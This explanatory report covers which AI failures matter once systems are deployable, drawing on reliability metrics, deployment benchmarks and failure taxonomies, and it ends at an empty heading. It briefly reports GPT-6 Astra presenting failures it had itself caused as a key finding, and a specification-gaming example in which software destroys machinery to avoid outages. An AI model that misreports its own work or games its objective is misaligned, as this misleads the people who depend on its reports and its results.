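# Which failures matter most once AI is capable enough to deploy

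## What does it mean for AI to be capable enough, and what can still go wrong?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that turn input into predictions, recommendations, text, decisions or actions. Most current systems use machine learning, in which developers adjust a mathematical model until its outputs fit a large set of examples or score highly on some measure of success, instead of writing the rules by hand. An organisation deploys a system when it uses it on real cases, where the outputs have consequences.

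An AI system can do its task well and still harm people once it is in use. It may make more mistakes about some groups than others (group bias). It may face conditions unlike those in which its developers trained and tested it (distribution shift), or meet the objective they specified without achieving what they intended (specification gaming). People who work with the system also make mistakes, such as accepting its output without checking it properly, and these can turn a small technical fault into an accident. To judge which of these problems matters most, we first need to distinguish some terms that people often conflate when they talk about AI.

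### Capability, reliability and safety

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average. Developers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and report the share of tasks the system completes successfully.

Reliability is a different property from capability. A reliable system performs the same way each time, keeps working when conditions change, and fails in ways people can foresee. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, defines reliability in the older engineering sense, as the ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions.

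Two AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal a user has set, can be equally capable but differ in how predictably they fail. Suppose each handles 90 of 100 customer requests correctly. One always fails on the same ten, all of them refunds in a foreign currency, so its owner can send those to staff. The other fails on a different ten every day, so its owner doesn't know which requests to check. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to the usual focus on mean success rates because it hides such differences, and they propose a dozen separate metrics for what the mean leaves out. How much the difference matters depends on autonomy, meaning how much a system does between one point of human involvement and the next. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be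 a useful assistant, since a person reviews its work, but unacceptable running alone.

Safety is different from reliability. NIST defines it by whether a system leads to a state in which "human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered". The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, writing in Communications of the ACM, notes that a gun fired in an empty desert is as reliable as one fired in a crowded mall, but much less dangerous. She also describes a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while polluting everything around it. The safety of software also depends on where it is used. A guidance program that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket led to an explosion when engineers reused it in Ariane 5.

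*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) points to the many technologies that work safely with imperfect parts because the surrounding system stops their errors from reaching anyone. But Kroll, Smart and colleagues stress in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. (AUC, "area under the curve", is a common performance score.) They argue that a good score is necessary but describes only a component, while safety is a property of the whole system of software, staff, incentives and procedures.

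A system can do what its designers intended and still be unsafe. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a self-driving car. A system requirement is that the car move into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if that would force other road users to brake, accelerate or swerve beyond a set limit. A car could meet the system requirement every time and still endanger other road users by violating the safety requirement.

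### What a decision to deploy rests on

Nobody has set a number at which AI becomes capable enough to deploy. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" but does not specify the level. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap. In practice, the case for deployment usually rests on an average success rate or on a comparison with the people or software now doing the job.

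Common practice may fall short of even that. According to *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), only 39% of surveyed teams compared their agents with existing software or human work, and 26% reported that no meaningful baseline existed. In the paper's case studies, three-quarters of the teams had no benchmark set. They relied on user feedback, monitoring after release, and A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions.

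An average can mislead badly. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss an app that claims to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. If two people in a thousand had the disease, it would be right 998 times and miss both of them. Accuracy also weighs a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, which few patients would accept.

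Comparing AI systems with people can also hide the risk of shared flaws. A system may match the average doctor's error rate, but different doctors make different mistakes, while a widely used model has the same flaw everywhere. Arnold and Toner (2021) warned in the policy brief *AI Accidents* that if a whole fleet of self-driving cars shares one image-recognition program, a flaw in it could make any of the cars crash.

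*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether an agent that is right on 80% of cases is ready to deploy depends on whether anyone can identify the wrong 20% and pass them to a person, and on what the extra review costs. In a test on audits of patient records, two agents scored 72.8% and 72.5% unaided. To qualify at a target of 76% under the oversight rule tested, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. Whether a system is capable enough therefore depends on the job it does and the people checking it.

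### Errors, faults, failures and risk

Engineers have exact words for things going wrong, although their standards disagree about them. One widely used set comes from Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its entry for *error* (2024) defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed or observed value and the correct one. Its entry for *fault* (2015) defines a fault as an inability to perform as required because of an internal state, and says that a fault may originate in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance. Its entry for *failure* (2015) defines a failure as the "loss of ability to perform as required". A fault is therefore a state and a failure is an event, a contrast made explicit in Electropedia's later entry for *failure* (2020), from the section on lighting. A failure mode is the way a failure occurs. Electropedia's examples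 include a valve that does not open and a software timeout that comes too early.

Suppose that the developers of a skin-cancer app train its model almost entirely on photographs of pale skin, and the model cannot recognise melanoma on dark skin. This is a fault, and it exists even if nobody with dark skin ever opens the app. If a user with dark skin photographs a melanoma and the app returns "harmless", that output is an error, and the app has failed to do what the user needed. The failure mode is "misses melanoma on dark skin", and it will recur until somebody removes the fault.

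Other sources order these terms differently. Khlaaf follows a joint ISO, IEC and IEEE standard in which an error can be the human action that caused the problem, and the fault is its manifestation in the software. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) defines an error as a static condition that may lead to a failure, which is close to what the electrotechnical vocabulary calls a fault. It is simplest to call a person's slip a mistake and keep "error" for a wrong output. The electrotechnical definition of a failure mode also covers functions lost through human action, "whether committed or omitted", so it includes a reviewer's approval of a wrong diagnosis.

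These definitions depend heavily on the words "as required", and with AI it is often unclear what was required. If the requirement is the objective that the developers wrote down, a system that games this objective has not failed. Specification gaming counts as a failure only if the requirement is the purpose the developers had in mind. That reading fits the engineering vocabulary well enough, since a fault can originate in the specification.

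A failure mode does not yet amount to a risk. Khlaaf separates a hazard, a condition that can result in harm, from the risk, which also takes in how probable and how severe the harm would be. The legal definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page of the AI Act likewise combines the probability of harm with its severity. In the simplest form one multiplies them:

expected harm = probability of the failure × average harm when it happens

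Multiplying a failure's frequency by its severity can rank a rare failure above a common one, but the resulting average can still hide a rare catastrophe. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% should not get credit for usually being safe.

### Robustness, specification and assurance

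Arnold and Toner's brief also sorts AI failures into three categories, a scheme they credit to Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the safety team at the AI laboratory DeepMind. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the brief in July 2021, before ChatGPT and before AI agents came into wide use. Arnold and Toner focus on accidents rather than deliberate misuse, and they illustrate each category with fictional scenarios, most based on real incidents.

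A robustness failure occurs when abnormal or unexpected inputs make a system malfunction. For example, an app trained and tested mainly on data from northern Europe misses skin cancers in Black users, and hundreds of people die.

A failure of specification occurs when a system pursues a goal subtly different from the one its designer or operator intended. For example, software told to minimise unplanned outages on a chip factory's packaging line might destroy the machines that make the chips, so that the packaging line never starts and therefore can't break down.

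A failure of assurance occurs when people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it runs. For example, dispatchers in New York watch a program send ambulances from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens, but do not intervene because its strange decisions have always turned out well.

Distribution shift is the central case of a robustness failure. Specification gaming is one kind of specification failure. Arnold and Toner also include navigation apps that direct drivers into a wildfire because nobody built fire conditions into the route calculation. The ambulance dispatchers show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than other evidence, which is an assurance failure.

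Human mistakes can also trigger other kinds of failure, such as failures of robustness. In another of the scenarios, an engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a live feed, a utility's software wrongly detects a large surplus of electricity, and a region loses power.

Group bias falls outside the scheme because the term describes who bears the errors, not how they arise. Unrepresentative data caused it in the skin-cancer scenario, but a badly chosen objective can also cause it, and weak monitoring lets it persist. In the scenario, public health researchers notice the rise in late diagnoses only after a few years. One accident can thus involve group bias, distribution shift and poor oversight at once. Scott and Yampolskiy's earlier scheme avoids some of this overlap by sorting failures along separate dimensions: their consequences, the degree of human intention, how preventable they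 were, and the stage of the product's life at which they entered. This helps assign responsibility but is less useful for explaining how a failure happens.

### Three senses of "dominate"

Saying that one failure mode dominates may mean that it happens most often, that it causes the most expected harm, or that reducing it would lower total risk more than reducing any other. A different failure mode can fit each of these meanings.

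Suppose a hospital uses AI to sort referral letters. In an average year, the system sends 1,000 letters to the wrong clinic, and each error costs £50 in staff time, or £50,000 in total. Twice a year, it marks an urgent case as routine because the referral is on an unfamiliar form from another hospital. The hospital values the harm at £100,000 per case, or £200,000 a year. Twenty times a year, a hurried clerk approves a priority that the system had marked as doubtful. Each of these approvals costs £6,000, or £120,000 a year.

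Misdirected letters are the most frequent failure, but unfamiliar forms do the most expected harm. The hospital cannot know which forms will change next, and extra testing would prevent only a tenth of that harm, saving £20,000. A second signature on doubtful cases would cost the same as the testing and prevent half of the clerks' bad approvals, saving £60,000. That is more than the hospital would save by eliminating misdirected letters, so if it aims to lower total risk, it should address the clerks' bad approvals first.

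Frequency is the easiest of the three to measure because it requires only a record of incidents, the documented events in which an AI system caused, contributed to or nearly caused harm. Measuring expected harm also requires putting a value on each event. The effect of a remedy is even harder to estimate because failure modes interact. For example, a clerk with time to read the letters properly might also notice the urgent case on the unfamiliar form, which would remove part of the £200,000 as well.

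## Are AI systems already capable enough for practical use?

Ranking the failures of deployed AI only makes sense if the systems do their jobs most of the time. If most of them don't work, that is the problem to fix first, and it hardly matters whether group bias or distribution shift comes second. Only a few years ago, some researchers argued that the market was full of AI products that didn't work.

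### The objection that AI does not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that "deployed AI systems often do not work," and that critics of AI, like its salespeople, wrongly assumed they did. Ethics guidelines warned that criminals would misuse powerful systems, and fairness researchers looked for ways to give up a little accuracy for more equal treatment, but few people asked whether the systems were accurate in the first place. A Michigan program called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the people accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

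Raji and colleagues studied how AI products fail using a public repository of over 800 AI incidents and controversies, which relies on contributions from journalism professionals. They kept the 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 that involved products described as using AI, machine learning or data, and in which a failure of the technology itself had reportedly caused harm. They labelled each case with a cause, then merged and regrouped the labels over several rounds into four categories.

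The first category is impossible tasks. No model can predict from a face whether someone will commit crimes, because appearance has no real connection with the propensity to commit them. Predictive policing fails in practice because it needs accurate data on when and where crimes occur, and police records cover only the crimes that people report or officers look for.

Engineering failures come from choices during development. Idaho built a formula to set Medicaid support for people with disabilities after throwing out two-thirds of its records, which were full of entry errors and data that made no sense. In the UK, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English exam. ETS classed 97% of tests as suspicious, and the Home Office began cancelling visas without getting an expert opinion on the method. Engineering failures also include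 missing safety features, as with a smoke detector that people could accidentally switch off by waving a hand.

Other systems fail only after deployment, under new conditions, under deliberate attack or in unplanned uses. In one year, Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches.

The last category is communication failures. The start-up ScaleFactor advertised AI that could replace accountants, while dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand. Amazon promoted its facial recognition service with a confidence threshold of 80% or 85%. After the American Civil Liberties Union used the default setting and the service falsely matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots, Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95% or 99%.

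These cases show that organisations will deploy a product without good evidence that it works, and sometimes despite good evidence of failure. New York's transit authority, for example, went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. We can't use these cases to estimate how often AI fails, because each one entered the repository after something had gone wrong, and nobody counted the systems that worked.

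Raji and colleagues wrote before the release of ChatGPT, and part of their evidence is now out of date. They called worries about losing control of highly intelligent systems "extremely premature" because those worries assume that the industry can get AI to carry out a clearly stated objective. One of their examples was a language model in Google's search engine that could not handle negation. When someone asked what to do during a seizure, it returned a list of things not to do. The best models of 2026 can complete whole commissioned projects to a professional standard, though they did so in fewer than half of the cases tested. But better models do not solve every problem in the taxonomy. They still cannot learn from crime data that do not exist, and companies can oversell them just as easily.

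### The evidence in late 2026

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether AI can do paid work. It contains 240 projects, most of them past jobs that the researchers bought from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including architecture, product design, video, audio, data analysis and computer games. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

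Each project consists of a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people independently compare the two versions and decide whether a reasonable client would accept that the agent's work answers the brief at least as well as the professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects where the majority says yes. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on the simpler question of whether a client would accept the work.

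In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed only 2.5% of projects. Many of the failures were crude. Over a third of the deliverables were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes, and 17.6% had problems such as corrupt or empty files. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3% in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Claude Opus 5.5 second at 21.3%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

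Some of this progress came from giving the agents better resources. For its mid-2026 round, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it found the work acceptable or the money ran out. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 per project, not far below the median price for human work. Someone who types the same brief into a chat window will probably get worse results.

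The index also leaves out much ordinary work, such as projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to correlate with real usefulness. But they point out that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean AI could take over a whole profession.

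Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a stricter standard. It gives models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and grades the output as it would an employee's. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average of 65% for the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch tested six models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six met the staff standard on any task.

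A model can satisfy four-fifths of the requirements and still fail every time, because one serious flaw is enough to make a piece of work unusable. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their limit on text so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employee who submitted this report would have to redo it, however good the rest was.

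The result is less bleak than "none of six" suggests. Two Claude models reached the level that Epoch expects of a contractor, though not of an employee, when they analysed a data centre. Epoch had also already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, so the remaining tasks were those that models had not yet mastered.

The strongest result of the autumn was Microsoft's study of its medical diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, published in Science on 22 October 2026. The system starts without a full case history. It simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide together what to ask the patient and which examinations and tests to order, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Develops AI Tool That Can Diagnose 'Sequentially' Like A Doctor* (2026). On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, it found the right diagnosis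 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with access to reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that a first version of the system solved up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. In *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, The Stack asked whether the system was good at "finding zebras, not recognising horses", meaning rare diseases rather than common ones. The emergency cases in the new study partly answer this criticism, though the system's lead is smaller on the more typical cases. But all of the patients were simulated, so none of them forgot a symptom or missed a scan, and nobody's health depended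 on the diagnosis. The study did not establish any effect on real patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, although Microsoft plans a hospital study.

### Why 90% is enough for one job and too little for another

These results seem to contradict each other because the three tests set different standards. Microsoft compared its system with what generalist physicians actually achieve, and the system did far better at a difficult part of their work. The Remote Labor Index measures whether a freelance client would accept the AI's work, and two times in five the work was acceptable. Epoch, a research group, asked whether it could use the AI's work without corrections, and the work was never quite good enough.

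The jobs themselves also differ in ways that a success rate cannot show. It matters how cheaply someone can check an output, how much an error costs, and whether a person reviews the work before it has any effect. If one ignores the price of the AI itself, the expected cost of using it on one task is roughly:

with review = cost of the check + (1 − success rate) × cost of the repair

without review = (1 − success rate) × cost of an undetected error

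Suppose an AI system succeeds 90% of the time, and a programmer asks it for a short script that would take an hour of their time, or £60, to write by hand. Running the script on test data takes two minutes, or £2, and exposes any mistake. One time in ten, the programmer has to write the script by hand. The expected cost is £2 + 0.1 × £60 = £8, a saving of £52. Because testing costs so little, the programmer would save money with any system that succeeded more than about 3% of the time.

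Suppose a law firm wants the same system, with its 10% failure rate, to list the unusual clauses in a 200-page contract. A lawyer charges £300 for this, made up of £280 for reading the contract and £20 for writing the list. If the list leaves out an important clause, the client loses £20,000 on average. The list doesn't show what it omits, so a reviewer has to read the whole contract to check it. With a full review, the expected cost is £280 + 0.1 × £20 = £282, which is 6% less than the lawyer's fee. Without a review, the expected loss is 0.1 × £20,000 = £2,000, nearly seven times the fee. To break even without review, the system would need to succeed 98.5% of the time.

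This assumes the lawyer never misses anything. If lawyers miss an important clause in one contract in a hundred, their work really costs £500 per contract (the fee plus £200 in expected losses), and the break-even point for the AI falls to 97.5%. The worse people are at a job, the lower the standard AI has to meet. This is why Microsoft's comparison with physicians matters so much, even though a wrong diagnosis can do far more harm than a missed clause.

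The price of running an AI is often small enough to leave out when calculating whether it is worth using. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Fable 5.1 on tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%) for a total of $75, or about $1.20 per run. The calculation also leaves out whether the same tasks fail on every run, which affects how easily a user can learn what to check.

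Many projects in the Remote Labor Index resemble the script more than the contract. Evaluators needed 11.4 minutes on average to judge work that typically took a professional many hours, although they could compare it with the professional's version, which a real client would not have. A client who can spot a bad logo at a glance might reasonably try an agent that succeeds 41% of the time, and hire a designer if the result is poor. Epoch's research tasks are closer to the contract. Someone had to understand the experiment well enough to see why so many runs came back empty in order to discover that GPT-6 Astra's "finding" was a mistake in the set-up.

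Checking models' work may also become harder as they improve. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that, on a test of 91 office tasks, weaker models overlook whole files or return unusable results. Stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that a reader would notice only by combining several sources. The best model at the time, Fable 5, fully solved 3% of the tasks. A reviewer can reject a corrupt file in seconds but needs much longer to find one wrong assumption in a polished report.

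The Center for AI Safety found that AI does not yet work well for checking AI-produced freelance projects. It built an automated judge and tuned it on older models until its verdicts matched those of people. The judge then passed 17.9% of the work of a newer model, GPT-5.5, although human evaluators had accepted only 6.25%. On one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are weak at operating 3D software.

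Whether a model is capable enough depends on the task, even when the tasks are closely related and within the same organization. Fable 5.1 was good enough for Epoch's basic charts, and Hong and colleagues say that Epoch now partly automates that work. The same model was not good enough for Epoch's designed graphics, where it produced a cluttered chart with too much information.

### Has AI passed the threshold?

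People who think AI is already capable enough can point to a wide range of uses. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra, and its writers tried the model on every practical task they could think of. They concluded that it belongs to a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's engineers used both models for software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

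For many everyday purposes, the best model is now more than people need. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the best model will not be appreciably better than the lesser Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) says that the model is not worth its price for many tasks. This suggests that AI is already capable enough for many practical uses, because users would want every improvement they could get if it were generally too weak to be useful.

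Supporters can also object to Epoch's standard, since few organisations expect a new colleague's first draft to need no corrections. A system that does most of a task and leaves the rest to a competent person can be well worth having, as long as that person can find the faults. Supporters can also point to the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. At that rate, an argument based on what AI cannot do today may soon be out of date.

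Sceptics reply that tests cover the parts of a job that are easiest to test. Someone has already written the brief, gathered the files and decided what counts as finished, which is the difficult part of many jobs. Hong and colleagues observe that AI does better on clearly defined tasks than on those that need judgement, and that its economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They suggest the gap may exist because a person still has to evaluate work that is 65% right and fix each mistake. People who see AI as a normal technology that organisations absorb gradually would expect such a lag anyway.

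Business use doesn't prove that AI is capable enough, because businesses also adopt systems that don't work. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that nine out of ten US landlords use automated tenant screening reports, which have been described as "cheap and fast—but not necessarily accurate". Hundreds of hospitals used a model from the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outside researchers found that it was poorly calibrated for other hospitals. Companies may be no more careful with AI agents. Most of the teams surveyed for *Measuring Agents in Production* had never compared their agents with existing software or human work.

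Supporters have the better case where errors do little harm and are easy to see, as with code that comes with good tests, or where the human alternative is poor, while sceptics have the better case where an error does serious harm and looks just like a correct answer. A useful system can become dangerous, even if its code stays the same, when an organisation starts using it for work where errors are harmful and hard to spot, or stops reviewing its output because it is usually right.

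## Do more capable systems also become more dependable?

An organisation that stops checking an AI agent's work because the agent is usually right assumes that it has become dependable as well as capable. A high success rate is weak evidence of dependability, because organisations use the same agent thousands of times, and a failure rate that looks small for one run makes at least one failure almost certain over many runs.

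### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its runs, and each run is independent. Its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to succeed on 98.7% of its runs.

The result is very different if the failures are not random. The agent from earlier always fails the same ten of 100 tasks, whereas an erratic agent might have a 90% chance of success on every task. If both attempt each task eight times, the consistent agent completes 90 tasks on all eight attempts and the erratic agent only about 43. But the erratic agent completes practically all 100 tasks at least once, while the consistent agent still completes only 90.

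Researchers use two measures to capture this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If the agent's chance of success on a task is p, and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Both are calculated for each task and then averaged across tasks. A programmer with good tests can run an agent several times and keep the version that works, so pass@k is the relevant figure. For an agent that issues refunds, the relevant figure is pass^k, because the agent has to get every refund right.

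Real agents fall between the two extremes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A run counted as a success only if the agent left the company's records in the right state and changed nothing else. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If its failures had been spread at random over all the tasks, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them every time, so most of its successes came from tasks it could do every time. Kimi-K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, was only nine points behind on single runs, at 57.4%, but completed just 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times.

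The agent that performs better on average may also be less dependable. In the coding test *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. Over five attempts, Opus 5.5 solved 47 tasks at least once, against 36 for Astra, but Astra solved 15 tasks on all five attempts and Opus 5.5 only nine. A stable benchmark score also doesn't mean that a model behaves consistently. Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied the most, but its total score changed least between runs of the benchmark because gains on some tasks offset losses on others.

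### Four parts of reliability

Repeated success is only one part of what engineers mean by reliability. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked at how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing judge their systems, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measure these with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

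Consistency means doing the same thing under the same conditions. New York City's chatbot for businesses lacked it: ten journalists asked it the same question and got different, incorrect answers. The main metric is outcome consistency. If p̂ is the share of runs on which the agent completed a task, then for that task:

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

An agent that succeeds on all five runs of a task scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because the metric measures only repeatability. Four successes out of five give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. The overall score is the average across tasks.

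Early versions of the study used a faulty formula for consistency, as Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains. The formula compared the variance of the results with p̂(1 − p̂), which is itself the variance for pass/fail results, and its estimate of the variance was slightly too high. Every task with mixed results therefore scored 0, even if the agent had succeeded four times out of five. The corrected formula compares the variance with 1/4, its maximum for pass/fail results. The consistency scores of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's announcement of the study, came from the old formula, which Princeton University's *Methodology* page still prints.

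The other consistency metrics cover how the agent works. Two of them compare successful runs of the same task, one by the mix of actions the agent used and the other by the order it took them in. An agent that sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock, and sometimes after, can complete both purchases correctly and still cause trouble if interrupted halfway. Resource consistency measures how much the agent's use of time, money and computing varies between runs.

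Robustness is the ability to keep working when conditions change, and there are three metrics for it. Researchers make the agent's tools fail, change the format of its data and tools, or reword its instructions. In each case:

robustness = accuracy after the change ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

Predictability concerns whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail. After each task, the agent states how confident it is that it succeeded. It is well calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80%. To measure this, researchers sort the tasks into ten bands by stated confidence:

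calibration = 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate, weighted by the number of tasks in each band

Confidence ratings can be well calibrated without being useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that someone who always states the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no hint about which answers are right. Discrimination measures how well the ratings separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

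Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always states 70% confidence. Its calibration is 1 and its discrimination is 0.5. A second agent has the same success rate but states 90% when it succeeds and 50% when it fails. Its calibration is only 0.78, but its discrimination is 1, and its owner could catch every failure by sending any task rated below 60% to a person. The third metric, the Brier score, reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). The first agent scores 0.79 and the second scores 0.92.

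Safety has two metrics. Compliance is the share of tasks on which the agent committed no violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or opening an account without checking the customer's identity. Harm severity covers only the tasks with a violation and depends on how bad the worst violation was. Multiplying the frequency of violations by their average severity gives a risk, much like expected harm. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, and leaves out safety.

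### What the Princeton study found

The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model ran as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require several steps, such as searching the web and reading files. In τ-bench, simulated customers ask an airline to change, cancel or refund their bookings. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

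The researchers ran every task five times, with the models' randomness set to zero where the provider allowed it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, they injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into the agents' tools, or changed details such as date formats and field names. GPT-4o also read the run records and judged how serious any violations were.

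Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents often failed on tasks they had completed before. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

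Rewording the instructions hurt performance more than breaking the tools did. On the tracker's leaderboard, the worst-affected agent lost 24% of its normal accuracy when the wording changed, and the least affected lost 4%. Most of the leading models still performed well on τ-bench, where only a few actions make sense however a customer phrases the request. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and never recover.

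Calibration improved clearly, especially in Anthropic's models. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Across the leaderboard, discrimination scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, which completed 80% of its tasks, had one of the two lowest scores, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying the tasks it had got wrong. Newer models also broke fewer rules. Most violations were minor or moderate, and the most common kind was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

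Some of these results are weaker than they look. The good scores for handling faults are due in large part to the test's design. The test injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but its software then retried the call up to three times, with a higher chance of success each time. Based on the published code, a fault reached the agent on only about 2% of calls. The rewordings are also imperfect. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its rewordings names Paris, which saves the agent a step.

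The finding on consistency also needs qualifying. With the corrected formula, the four most accurate agents on the leaderboard also have the four highest outcome consistency scores, from 0.81 to 0.87. This is partly because agents that rarely fail score higher even if their failures are random. Over five runs, an agent that fails at random half of the time would score 0.20 on average, while one that fails at random a tenth of the time would score 0.71. The metric therefore does not fully separate reliability from accuracy, although the researchers designed it to.

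Whether the gains in reliability look small depends on how they are measured. The lowest overall reliability score on the leaderboard is 0.69, for an agent that completed 16.7% of its tasks, and the highest is 0.87, for one that completed 74.6%. The 0.18 difference in reliability looks modest next to the 58-point difference in accuracy. The two gains are much closer when measured against the room for improvement, since the second agent's shortfall from a perfect reliability score is 58% smaller than the first's and its failure rate is 70% lower.

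Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do. They also used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step) for each benchmark, and a different scaffold could change the results. The AI judge for safety can also make mistakes. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, added that equal weights in the overall score make little sense because different failures matter to a bank and a research assistant. The reviewer also asked whether the metrics overlap, which would make the score count the same quality twice.

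### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

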